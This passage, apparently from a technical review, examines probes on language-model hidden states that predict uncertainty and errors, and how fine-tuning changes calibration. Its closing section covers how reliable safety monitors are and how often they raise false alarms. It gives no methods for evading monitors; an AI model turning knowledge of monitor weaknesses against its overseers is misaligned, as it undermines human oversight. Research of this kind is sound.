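A probe can also predict how much a model's answers vary, and training it doesn't require knowing which answers are right. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and calculated the entropy of the groups. Seven answers of "Canberra" and three of "Sydney" have a semantic entropy of 0.61 nats, while ten answers spread evenly over five cities have 1.61. They then labelled each question as low or high entropy and trained a logistic regression to predict the label from the hidden state of a single answer.

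Across several models and four datasets, these probes detected high entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. They performed only slightly worse when applied to the hidden state just before the first token of the answer. This fits the proposed explanation of semantic calibration, in which a model can estimate the distribution of its answers before it starts generating one.

Semantic entropy probes predicted errors about as well as correctness probes on familiar datasets and better on new ones. Sampling ten answers worked better still. Kossen and colleagues also found semantic entropy easier to predict than correctness. They suggest this is because entropy is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on facts outside it.

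Orgad and colleagues' results on types of error support the same conclusion. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes on the model's hidden states to recognise different patterns in the answers. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Scattered guesses are thus much easier to detect from the hidden states than repeated mistakes, which are also the errors that sampling misses.

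Kossen and colleagues' probes had one of their highest AUROCs on a set of biomedical questions, probably because many of the questions called for a yes or no. Answers to such questions can have only a few different meanings, so their entropy tends to be low, and a probe could score well just by recognising the type of question.

In a better test, they gave the model a passage containing the answer along with each trivia question. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell, even though the probe hadn't been trained with such passages.

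### Probing for epistemic uncertainty

High semantic entropy can mean that the model doesn't know the answer or that the question has several acceptable ones. To separate these cases, Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, compare the model's prediction for each token with that of an ideal model:

cross-entropy = entropy of the ideal prediction + divergence of the model from the ideal

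The first term is the aleatoric uncertainty and the second is the epistemic uncertainty. When a model splits evenly between two options, its uncertainty is therefore all aleatoric if the ideal model also splits evenly, and all epistemic if the ideal model is certain.

Nobody has the ideal model, so Bakman and colleagues replace it with the same model given the best possible prompt. They prove that

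divergence ≤ 2 × ‖W‖ × ‖h* − h‖

where h is the last hidden state, h* is what it would be under the best prompt, and ‖W‖ measures the size of the output weights. Since nobody can find the best prompt either, they guess how the two states differ when a model answers questions about a supplied text. They propose three features: reliance on the text, comprehension of it, and honesty. To find the direction for reliance, for example, they compared hidden states under instructions to look at the text and to use the model's own knowledge. They then learned how to weight the three features from 256 answers labelled right or wrong.

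For Llama-3.1-8B, the combined score had AUROCs of 0.75, 0.78 and 0.74 on three datasets, compared with 0.75, 0.73 and 0.75 for the best competing method on each. Random directions did much worse than the chosen ones on a related measure, so the choice of features mattered.

The connection to epistemic uncertainty is looser. The inequality only sets an upper limit, so a large distance between hidden states can accompany a tiny divergence. The best prompt also has to work for all questions, so it can't supply every fact the original model lacks, and the "ideal" model may still lack some of them. Since the weights come from correctness labels, the result is in practice a correctness probe limited to three interpretable directions.

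*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) includes a cleaner test on artificial questions. Half the question types had a random answer that stayed fixed throughout training, so a model could memorise it. The others had a new random answer each time. When the prompt supplied an answer, the trained model changed its prediction only if the question had a fixed answer. It had therefore learned from single answers to treat ignorance and chance differently. However, the first digit of every question indicated its type, so the model didn't have to work this out from what it had memorised.

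### Comparing probes with the model's own output

A probe is only worth training if it adds to what the output already shows. Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, tested an elaborate probe on multiple-choice questions. At each layer they fitted two Bayesian linear models that predict the layer's activations from those of the previous layer, one for correct answers and one for incorrect answers. The probe then used how well each model fitted a new case. These are the AUROCs, with the hidden-state methods combined with the output probability:

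| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-8B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest output probability | 0.809 | 0.650 | 0.791 | 0.743 |
| Raw hidden states | 0.811 | 0.829 | 0.795 | 0.769 |
| Best Bayesian version | 0.812 | 0.829 | 0.796 | 0.770 |

The Bayesian models added almost nothing beyond the raw hidden states. The hidden states added little beyond the output probability, except in Qwen3-8B, whose output probability was a poor predictor. On open-ended trivia questions, a simpler probe did better than semantic entropy in all four models, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90 compared with 0.79 to 0.84.

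Sarfati and colleagues compared probes with stated confidence in Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast news events. Probes on the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason, reached an AUROC of about 0.76. The probe they finally chose, which uses hidden states from late in the reasoning, scored 0.756, and the model's final stated probability scored 0.758.

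The probe was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, with a calibration error of 0.044 against 0.093. When the stated confidence was 93%, the answer was right only 70% of the time. But this comparison favours the probe, because training fits its output to actual results, while the stated confidence was not corrected in this way. With equal discrimination, rescaling the stated confidence might have closed the gap. In a separate mathematics experiment with a model trained to be calibrated, rescaled stated confidence had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

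Probes did discriminate better than other confidence measures in some other models. On mathematics, a probe on Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.894, against 0.752 for a score based on token probabilities. On forecasting questions, probes on two GLM models scored 0.768 and 0.783, against 0.669 and 0.691 for the models' stated confidence. After Sarfati and colleagues removed runs in which the reasoning had already revealed the answer or its probability, the probe's advantage in the first GLM model shrank to 0.055, with a confidence interval that included zero. The advantage in the second was 0.110 and remained clear.

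An early probe can work because reasoning changes the model's forecasts little. When Sarfati and colleagues made a larger forecaster skip its reasoning, it gave its usual answer on 67% of questions and stated almost the same confidence. Reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

The news articles in the prompt could also explain part of a probe's AUROC. The 8B model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, but only 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't, so a probe could be detecting articles that point clearly to one answer. Training a classifier on only the text of the prompt would show how much of the AUROC this explains.

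Sarfati and colleagues also removed articles or inserted false ones, and found that the probe's reading moved in the same direction as the forecast in 84% of cases. In 107 cases, removing an article clearly changed the forecast, but the written reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. The probe's reading still moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of these cases. The reading therefore depended on the evidence for a particular forecast, not only on the type of question.

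### A good ranking behind a bad threshold

Some researchers claim, based on successful probes, that language models' hidden states contain information about correct answers that the models' own answers don't show. Orgad and colleagues, for example, used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to each question. For some kinds of question, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points over ordinary decoding. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked how much of this information is already in the output probabilities.

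In one experiment, Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, was given 1,200 logic problems. Each problem listed premises and a conclusion, and the model had to answer YES or NO depending on whether the conclusion followed. Half the conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even on forms of argument that were missing from the probe's training data.

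The output also contained most of this information. The model's *margin* is its score for YES minus its score for NO, and it answers YES when the margin is above zero. Suppose three valid conclusions have margins of 4.0, 3.5 and 2.8, and three invalid ones have margins of 3.0, 2.0 and 1.5. The model answers YES to all six, but the valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine valid-invalid pairs, an AUROC of 0.89. Moving the threshold from 0 to 3.2 makes five of the six answers right.

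The real model was similar. Its margin had an AUROC of 0.887, but the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted one new threshold, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81% on forms of argument they had not used to fit it. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and required knowing only that half the conclusions were valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt instead moved the average margin almost exactly to zero and raised accuracy to 82%, while largely preserving the ranking.

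When a model's answers carry no information, comparing the margin with a probe gives one of three diagnoses:

| Diagnosis | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | High | High | Moving the threshold |
| Wrong readout direction | Near 0.5 | High | Access to the hidden states |
| Nothing there | Low | Low | Neither |

The margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden state. If validity affects only activations that don't contribute to this sum, no threshold on the margin can detect it, but a probe with different weights can. If a linear probe finds nothing beyond the margin, the information could still exist in a form that such a probe can't read.

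The small model's main problem was the threshold, with a smaller loss from the readout direction. Larger models had little of either (the last column uses unrounded values):

| Model size | Accuracy of the written answers | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | Probe's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.076 |
| 4 billion | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 | 0.010 |
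| 8 billion | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 | 0.008 |

The largest model's accuracy fell because 113 of its replies contained neither YES nor NO. Using its margin with a fitted threshold gave 94.2%.

The probe's advantage over the margin was 0.008, which removed about 40% of the 0.020 that separated the margin from a perfect ranking. In the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe gave the right verdict on 63% of the 82 problems that the model got wrong.

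The probe's advantage over the margin was also larger on a task that the model could only partly do. An ant moved around a grid, and the model had to say whether a stated final position was correct. For paths of two or three moves, the 0.6-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC of 0.59 and the probe had 0.70. For four to six moves, the margin had 0.54 and the probe 0.58, both close to the chance level of 0.5. The gap on the logic problems may therefore have shrunk partly because those problems were easy for the larger models.

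### What a probe may be reading

A probe that beats the output may still be reading something other than the model's uncertainty. Different controls test for different alternatives:

| Possible source of the signal | Control |
|---|---|
| Surface form of the answer | A classifier that uses only visible features of the answer |
| Difficulty of the question | A probe on another model's hidden states, or a comparison of answers to the same question |
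| Familiarity of the topic | Wrong answers about topics that the model has probably seen |

Villuri and colleagues tested the role of surface form by having models write the conclusions themselves. They described each answer by ten visible features, such as its length, format and completeness, and two strong language models labeled the answers for correctness. A classifier using only the visible features had an AUROC of 0.947 under a strict standard of correctness and 0.970 under a lenient one, compared with 0.818 and 0.837 for probes on the hidden states of the 4-billion-parameter model. The models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which made the errors easy to see, so the result may not extend to fluent but false answers.

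The labels can create a similar problem. When Villuri and colleagues labelled answers by matching keywords, the visible features scored about the same as the probes (0.870 and 0.856). Keyword matches depend partly on an answer's form, so a probe that detects form can appear to detect correctness.

Limiting answers to YES or NO removes these cues, but the conclusion being judged may contain others. In the logic problems, a probe scored 0.962 with the premises and still scored 0.817 without them, so much of the signal came from the plausibility of the conclusion. Plausibility helped little when the invalid conclusion only swapped the roles of two things, and the probe then scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. The grid task avoided the problem because every false position was the true endpoint of another path.

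Question difficulty is a particular concern for probes that read only the question. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) argues that cues in the question inflated some earlier results. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), probes predicted how difficult mathematics problems are for people (0.83 to 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match) better than they predicted the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). The match with the model's success rate weakened as the model reasoned for longer.

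*Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests whether a probe is detecting question difficulty by training a second probe on a different model's hidden states for the same questions. If the second probe predicts the first model's errors equally well, the signal doesn't depend on anything specific to that model. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) makes a similar comparison with fine-tuned models, in which Qwen2.5-72B predicted the correctness of Llama3-70B's answers better than Llama3-70B did. This could mean Llama has little special information about itself, or that Qwen's better judgment outweighs any such information.

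*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* avoids that ambiguity by comparing two models of roughly equal ability trained on different data. Each model estimated its own chance of success on questions that only one of the two could answer. One model's estimates averaged 46% on the questions it could answer and 41% on those only the other could answer. The other model's averages were 48% and 41%. The estimates therefore contained a small amount of information specific to each model.

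Models can also detect errors in text that they didn't write. *Grounding Probes* (2026) detects false statements using the hidden states of a separate model that only reads the text. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) used a small model to estimate which lines of code from much larger models needed changing. The small model's squared error was about 20% lower than that of always predicting the average rate. A probe on the model that wrote an answer may therefore be judging the text rather than detecting the model's uncertainty when it wrote it.

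Familiarity is harder to separate from uncertainty, since a model is usually less certain about topics that were rare in its training data. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model recalls knowledge, not whether its answer is true. The low AUROC for repeated mistakes in Orgad and colleagues' experiment fits this view, because a model may recall a common misconception as easily as a fact.

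If a test combines easy older questions with questions about events after the model's training, a probe can predict errors just by detecting the year 2025 in the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) addresses this by adding questions about obscure older facts, which the model probably saw in training but still gets wrong. It also counts a probe as evidence of internal information only if the probe beats a classifier that uses the prompt's year, subject, length and keywords.

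Comparing several answers to the same question keeps difficulty, topic and date constant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made this comparison in a model that passes its input through the same layers repeatedly. A probe used the hidden states partway through the reasoning to predict which option the model would choose. When the model went on to choose a wrong option, the probe picked the correct one 70% of the time. When two attempts at the same question ended in different options, the probe matched each attempt's own choice only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. The probe's predictions therefore seem to have depended on the question rather than the progress of a particular attempt, so the 70% result may not show hidden knowledge.

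Orgad and colleagues' probe did better on this kind of comparison. It improved accuracy by choosing among 30 answers to the same question, so it can't have relied on the question's difficulty or topic alone. It read the hidden states at the answer itself, which contain information about both the question and that particular answer. Ruling out surface form too would require running the same comparison with a classifier that sees only the text of the 30 answers.

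## What fine-tuning does to confidence inside and outside the model

Many of the language models in these probing experiments had already been fine-tuned. Probes on such a model show what its hidden states contain, but not what fine-tuning changed. Fine-tuning could have shifted the readout, so that the output expresses more or less confidence while the hidden states keep the same information. It could also have erased that information, or built a new representation of confidence in different activations.

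To tell these apart, researchers can train one probe before fine-tuning and another after it, then test both on the fine-tuned model:

| | Confidence in the output | New probe | Old probe, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted readout | Changes | Works as well as before | Works as well as before |
| Erased information | Ranks answers less well | Works less well | Works less well |
| New representation | May change | Works at least as well | Works less well |

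Overconfident output is consistent with every row, so calibration alone can't show which one applies. AUROC is a better measure of the probes than accuracy, because fine-tuning also changes how many answers are right. If a model gets 90% of questions right, a probe that always predicts "right" is 90% accurate, even though it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Why preference tuning weakens calibration

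Nakkiran and colleagues measured semantic confidence in the base model Mistral-7B and two models fine-tuned from it. The first had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which applies cross-entropy to example responses. The second had also gone through *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which uses pairs of responses labeled to show which one was better. The base and supervised versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated. Many other post-trained models they tested were also miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

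Their explanation is that cross-entropy rewards calibration and the other losses do not. Suppose a model's favourite answer is right on 70% of a group of questions, and its second choice is right on the other 30%. The model gives its favourite with probability q. Cross-entropy is lowest at q = 0.7. But if training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

expected reward = 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

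The reward rises until q = 1. At that point every sample agrees, so semantic confidence is 100% while accuracy is still 70%. Lowering q to match the accuracy would reduce the reward.

DPO is a less obvious case, because its loss is itself a kind of cross-entropy. It fits the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B, using the formula

log-odds of preferring A = β × (rise in the model's log-odds of A against B since DPO began)

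The constant β is often about 0.1. If judges prefer A 70% of the time, the left side is 0.85, so the loss is lowest once the model's log-odds have risen by 8.5. A model that began with odds of 7 to 3 in favour of A would end with odds of about 11,000 to 1. The loss is therefore proper for predicting preferences, but it pushes the model's own answer probabilities far from 70%. Actual training stops well short of this optimum, so the calculation shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

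### Supervised tuning and label smoothing

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that supervised fine-tuning also causes overconfidence, even though by this argument it should be harmless because it uses cross-entropy. They tested models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Instruction-tuned models were overconfident compared with their base versions, whichever instruction data their developers had used. They also ran supervised tuning themselves, which rules out preference training as the cause in those models.

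Their remedy is *label smoothing*. Ordinary cross-entropy treats the correct next token as having a probability of 1. With a smoothing rate of 0.1, the target gives that token about 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the whole vocabulary. The calibration errors on MMLU without and with smoothing were:

| Tuning data | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.343 → 0.125 |
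| Tulu 3 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.341 → 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | 0.071 → 0.014 | 0.038 → 0.016 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Accuracy changed by about one percentage point at most. Smoothing also lowered the error in every comparison on two other benchmarks. (For one of them, the figures printed for Gemma and Mistral after Alpaca tuning are identical, so one set is probably a copying error.)

The smoothed loss is not a proper scoring rule for the next token. If a token has a 70% chance of coming next, the loss is lowest when the model predicts about 63%, so a perfectly trained network would be underconfident. Smoothing presumably helps because ordinary tuning makes models overconfident for other reasons, and the two errors partly cancel.

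Label smoothing helped less in Llama models with one or three billion parameters. Huang and colleagues prove a lower limit on the entropy of a model's predictions. This limit rises with vocabulary size and falls as the hidden state gets wider. A small model with a large vocabulary may therefore be unable to become very overconfident, which leaves smoothing little to correct. Gemma-2-2B is an exception, since it has a narrow hidden state and a very large vocabulary but benefited most. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a cap on its output scores, but in their formula smaller scores raise the minimum entropy, so a cap should make overconfidence harder.

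The results for supervised tuning are less contradictory than they look. Nakkiran and colleagues show that one supervised model was better calibrated than its preference-tuned successor, but supervised tuning may still have done some harm. Cross-entropy rewards calibration only on the kind of text in the training set, so a model tuned on conversations can become overconfident about exam questions without raising its training loss. Huang and colleagues give a similar explanation and support it with an upper bound on the error for unfamiliar data. The bound gets looser when a model's features become more redundant, as earlier work found they do in fine-tuning. A looser bound doesn't necessarily mean a larger error, but the table is consistent with the idea that the choice of tuning data matters. Without smoothing, Llama-3-8B had an error of 0.113 after tuning on Alpaca and 0.038 after tuning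 on OpenHermes.

The two groups also measured different things: Nakkiran and colleagues the agreement among sampled answers to open questions, Huang and colleagues the probabilities of multiple-choice options. This can't be the whole explanation, because Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, used sampled answers and still found that supervised tuning raised calibration error. They measured semantic confidence from ten answers to each trivia question. They compared models trained to reason at length with the corresponding models without that training:

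| Reasoning model | Training for reasoning | Calibration error without it | Calibration error with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Supervised only | 0.110 | 0.183 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Supervised only | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| DeepMath-Zero | Rewards only | 0.114 | 0.156 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Supervised, then rewards | 0.146 | 0.120 |

The last row shows that training with rewards doesn't always worsen a model's calibration. These comparisons also mix the effect of training with that of reasoning before answering, which Nakkiran and colleagues found can itself disturb calibration in base models.

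### Probes on reasoning models

Yao and colleagues then asked whether the hidden states still contained the lost confidence. For each model, they trained a new probe on the hidden state at the last token of the question to predict whether the answer would be right. They report these probe accuracies:

| Reasoning model | Training for reasoning | Probe accuracy without it | Probe accuracy with it |
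|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Supervised, then rewards | 68.1% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Supervised, then rewards | 61.1% | 65.1% |
| DeepMath-Zero | Rewards only | 54.5% | 34.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Rewards only | 53.9% | 15.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Supervised only | 63.2% | 47.2% |

They conclude that training only with supervision or only with rewards removed information about uncertainty from the hidden states. The figures can't support this. A probe that answers a yes-or-no question should not be much less than 50% accurate, and it should be much more accurate than that when the model is nearly always wrong. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero answered 15.5% of the trivia questions correctly, so a probe that always predicted "wrong" would have been about 84.5% accurate.

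The probe's reported accuracy is also 15.5%, and nine of the ten probe accuracies match the models' own trivia accuracies to the last decimal place. A probe that always predicted "right" would produce nearly the same numbers, and so would a copying mistake. In either case, the table shows that some models became worse at trivia, but not whether their hidden states lost any information.

Even a real drop would be hard to interpret, because these probes read the hidden state before the reasoning begins. Yao and colleagues found that DeepMath-Zero got stuck repeating a flawed line of thought in 15% to 18% of its wrong answers, and that in about another 4% to 5% its final answer did not match its reasoning. A probe at the end of the question might fail to predict such errors even if it measured the model's knowledge of the subject perfectly.

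Fine-tuning changed the average weight nearly 300 times as much in GLM-4-Z1-32B as in DeepMath-Zero, but calibration improved in GLM-4-Z1-32B and worsened in DeepMath-Zero. The size of an update is therefore a poor guide to how much it damages calibration.

### Rewarding accurate statements of confidence

Training with rewards need not work against calibration if the reward includes the stated confidence. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer factual questions and then state a confidence p between 0 and 1. The reward was 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If answers of a certain kind are right with probability a,

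expected reward = a(2p − p²) − (1 − a)p² = 2ap − p²

The average reward, 2ap − p², is highest when the stated confidence p equals the accuracy a. For answers that are right 70% of the time, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average and stating 100% earns 0.40. This is Brier's rule written as a reward. It also rewards accuracy, because the highest possible average, a², rises with a.

Fine-tuning lowered the model's average stated confidence from 0.869 to 0.403, while accuracy rose slightly from 0.345 to 0.358. The reported calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, but the starting figure must be too low if it comes from the same answers, because calibration error can't be smaller than the starting model's gap of 0.52 between average confidence and accuracy. Other tests of the trained model gave calibration errors between 0.036 and 0.133. Training also made high confidence a better sign of a correct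 answer. On questions with a stated confidence of at least 0.7, 24% of attempts were right before training and 78% were right afterwards.

To see what had changed inside the model, Guo and colleagues compared its hidden states with those of the starting model using *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). In its common linear form, this is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y contain the two models' activations for the same inputs, with the averages subtracted, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A CKA of 1 means the inputs are arranged the same way in both models, apart from rotation and overall scale. At the token where the model outputs its confidence, CKA stayed close to 1.0 in every layer. Guo and colleagues conclude that the training sharpened a confidence signal the model already had.

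That is plausible, but CKA is a poor test of whether fine-tuning erased a model's representation of confidence, because it can stay high when that representation is lost and drop when it is kept. Suppose a model's activations vary along two independent directions, with variances of 100 and 1, and only the smaller one carries confidence. If fine-tuning erased the smaller direction, CKA would still be 0.99995. If fine-tuning instead preserved both directions and added an unrelated third one with a variance of 100, CKA would drop to 0.71.

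Guo and colleagues found that replacing the hidden state at the confidence digit hardly changed the output, while replacing hidden states at random points in the reasoning had a larger effect. They take this as tentative evidence that the model builds up its confidence as it reasons. If so, the states that produce the confidence may have changed more than the CKA values indicate, since those values were measured where the confidence appears.

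### Training a model to mark its doubts

In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues trained the same starting model to insert an uncertainty marker into its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact. This training changed the late layers, with CKA at the marker falling progressively towards the output. The weights changed by similar amounts and in similar parts of the network as in the confidence experiment, so the difference in CKA seems to come from what the model had to learn. Stating a number at the end only requires a better readout, whereas interrupting the reasoning requires the model to produce a token it would rarely have produced there.

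The reward was 5 for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it. If the marker doesn't affect the answer, and the answer is right with probability a, the expected rewards are

without the marker: 5a − 2(1 − a) = 7a − 2  
with the marker: 3.5a

The marker pays off when a is below 57%. It is therefore a yes-or-no report of whether confidence is above a fixed threshold.

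Across six sets of questions, the share of wrong answers with the marker rose from about 46% before training to 82% afterwards, but the share of right answers with it also rose, from about 3% to 36%. Moving the threshold on a single underlying confidence score could produce the results both before and after training, so the new activity in the late layers may not contain any new information about uncertainty. Better formatting complicates the comparison, because only 59% of responses had a proper final answer before training and nearly all did afterwards.

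There is also more direct evidence that much of the information was present before fine-tuning. A probe on the starting model's hidden states flagged 70% of the model's answers, including 86% of the wrong ones. Random flagging at the same rate would have caught 70% of the wrong answers.

Both experiments started with an instruction-tuned model, so they show what further training can do with the remaining confidence signal, but not how much of the base model's signal the instruction tuning had removed.

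### A bias that predates fine-tuning

Villuri and colleagues compared base and fine-tuned models. Their fine-tuned 0.6-billion-parameter model answered YES to every logic problem because its threshold was in the wrong place, although its margin ranked the conclusions well. This bias came from pretraining rather than preference training, which can make models agreeable, because the base version also answered YES almost every time. The base version's margin had an AUROC of 0.91 and averaged 2.6 standard deviations above zero. The bias was specific to the small model. In the base version of the 4-billion-parameter model, the average margin was close to zero and accuracy was already 91.4%.

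The fine-tuned small model had a larger bias than the base model, with an average margin 4.6 standard deviations above zero, but the difference may be due to the prompt format rather than fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models received the problems in a chat format, while the base models received them as text to complete. With the base model's prompt, the AUROC of the small fine-tuned model's margin fell from 0.887 to 0.60. The 4-billion-parameter model's AUROC was almost the same in both formats, at 0.979 with the chat format and 0.981 with the base prompt.

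Results with the chat format show that the small model still had the information after fine-tuning. Giving both versions the same completion prompt, which seems the fairest test, would have suggested that fine-tuning had removed most of it. Any comparison before and after fine-tuning could mislead in this way. Villuri and colleagues compared only output margins in the base models, so it's unknown whether probes would have shown the same pattern.

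### Carrying a probe from one version to another

Training a correctness probe requires examples of wrong answers, but strong models get most of the available questions right. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) therefore damaged a copy of a model so that it made mistakes on easy questions, trained a probe on the damaged copy, and applied the probe unchanged to the original model on hard questions.

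They damaged the copy in two ways, by applying dropout in the attention layers and by *unlearning*, a form of fine-tuning that raises the loss on chosen examples instead of lowering it. They trained the probes on about 1,000 easy science and common-sense questions. The tests used GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, and the science and engineering part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

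The main measure was the Brier score (lower is better). Compared with a probe trained on the undamaged model, dropout improved it in 11 of 12 settings and unlearning in 10. These are the results for probes that read the hidden state after the answer. The column headed "constant" is the score from always stating the model's true accuracy on that test:

| Model and test | Brier: ordinary probe | Brier: dropout probe | Brier: constant | AUROC: ordinary probe | AUROC: dropout probe |
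|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPQA | 0.494 | 0.227 | 0.186 | 0.685 | 0.624 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro | 0.423 | 0.219 | 0.232 | 0.741 | 0.708 |
| Phi-4, GPQA | 0.396 | 0.292 | 0.247 | 0.591 | 0.574 |
| Phi-4, MMLU-Pro | 0.265 | 0.206 | 0.218 | 0.683 | 0.655 |
| Gemma-3-12B, GPQA | 0.598 | 0.531 | 0.219 | 0.486 | 0.529 |
| Gemma-3-12B, MMLU-Pro | 0.387 | 0.301 | 0.249 | 0.732 | 0.694 |

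Most of the improvement comes from calibration. The ordinary probe was trained almost entirely on right answers and was far too confident on hard questions, while the dropout probe had learned to give lower probabilities. The dropout probe ranked answers slightly worse than the ordinary probe in five of the six rows, and it beat the constant in only two. However, the constant requires knowing the model's accuracy on the hard questions, and the method is meant to work without that information. On an easy test set, the dropout probes were often underconfident and less well calibrated than the ordinary ones.

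The direction that separates right from wrong answers in the damaged copy still mostly works in the original, with only a small loss in AUROC, so moderate damage leaves it largely intact. The loss was sometimes larger with unlearning, which is closer to real fine-tuning because it changes the weights permanently. For Llama on MMLU-Pro, the AUROC was 0.631, compared with 0.741 for the ordinary probe. But Hager and colleagues deliberately kept the changes small so that the two versions would stay similar. Full instruction and preference tuning might move the direction further.

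### How far the disagreement goes

Much of the variation in the confidence that models express comes from the training method. Rewarding only correctness favours overconfidence, and a reward based on the Brier score corrects it. Supervised tuning falls between the two, and its results depend on the tuning data.

Yao and colleagues report erasure in hidden states, while Guo and colleagues report almost unchanged geometry. These findings may not conflict, because the probe accuracies in the first study are not usable evidence, and the geometry in the second could stay the same even if some information disappeared. The evidence for erasure is currently weak, and the evidence for preservation is mostly indirect. If the findings do conflict, differences in method, model size and task could all be responsible. Yao and colleagues studied training aimed mainly at mathematics and other checkable problems,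 in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and probed the models before they reasoned. Guo and colleagues rewarded confidence directly in one 8-billion-parameter model and examined it at the point where it stated that confidence.

Researchers could settle this with open models by fine-tuning separate copies of one base model with cross-entropy, preferences, a reward for correctness and a reward for calibrated confidence. They would then apply the base model's probe and a newly trained one to each copy, at the same token and with a prompt format that suits that copy. They would test only questions that every copy answers the same way as the base model. This would keep the labels fixed, so a different set of mistakes could not explain a fall in AUROC.

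## Can safety monitors rely on these signals?

A high AUROC on a benchmark doesn't guarantee that a monitor will be reliable in use. The monitor has to stay accurate when the model is updated, since an update may move or weaken the signal that an old probe reads. It also has to raise few false alarms when bad outputs are only as common as they are in real use, work on tasks unlike those in its training data, and respond to the particular harm that worries its users.

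### False alarms when bad outputs are rare

Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are bad, and a monitor catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 outputs, 100 are bad, and the monitor flags 80 of these. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 good outputs. Only 80 of the 1,070 alarms, or about 7%, are real. For a share b of bad outputs, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f,

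share of alarms that are real = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

The AUROC doesn't depend on b, so it can't reveal this problem. If the scores of good and bad outputs follow normal distributions with the same spread, the monitor in the example has an AUROC of about 0.93. That is near the top of the range that correctness probes usually reach. A stricter threshold makes its alarms more trustworthy, but it then misses more of the bad outputs:

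| Good outputs flagged | Bad outputs caught | Alarms per 10,000 outputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1,070 | 7% |
| 1% | 42% | 141 | 30% |
| 0.1% | 17% | 27 | 63% |

### Nineteen signals under the same conditions

Probe studies often differ in features, training data and tests at once, which makes it hard to tell why one probe beats another. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, varied these choices separately. They computed 19 sets of features from hidden states, output probabilities, attention weights or combinations of these. For each set, they trained a linear probe to predict whether an answer was right. They used five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets in three formats: short factual questions, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice.

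The table gives AUROCs for five of the feature sets. The first results column averages all five models and the other two are for Qwen3-8B only, so small differences between columns mean little.

| Features | Same dataset | New dataset, same format | Different format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Last hidden state | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
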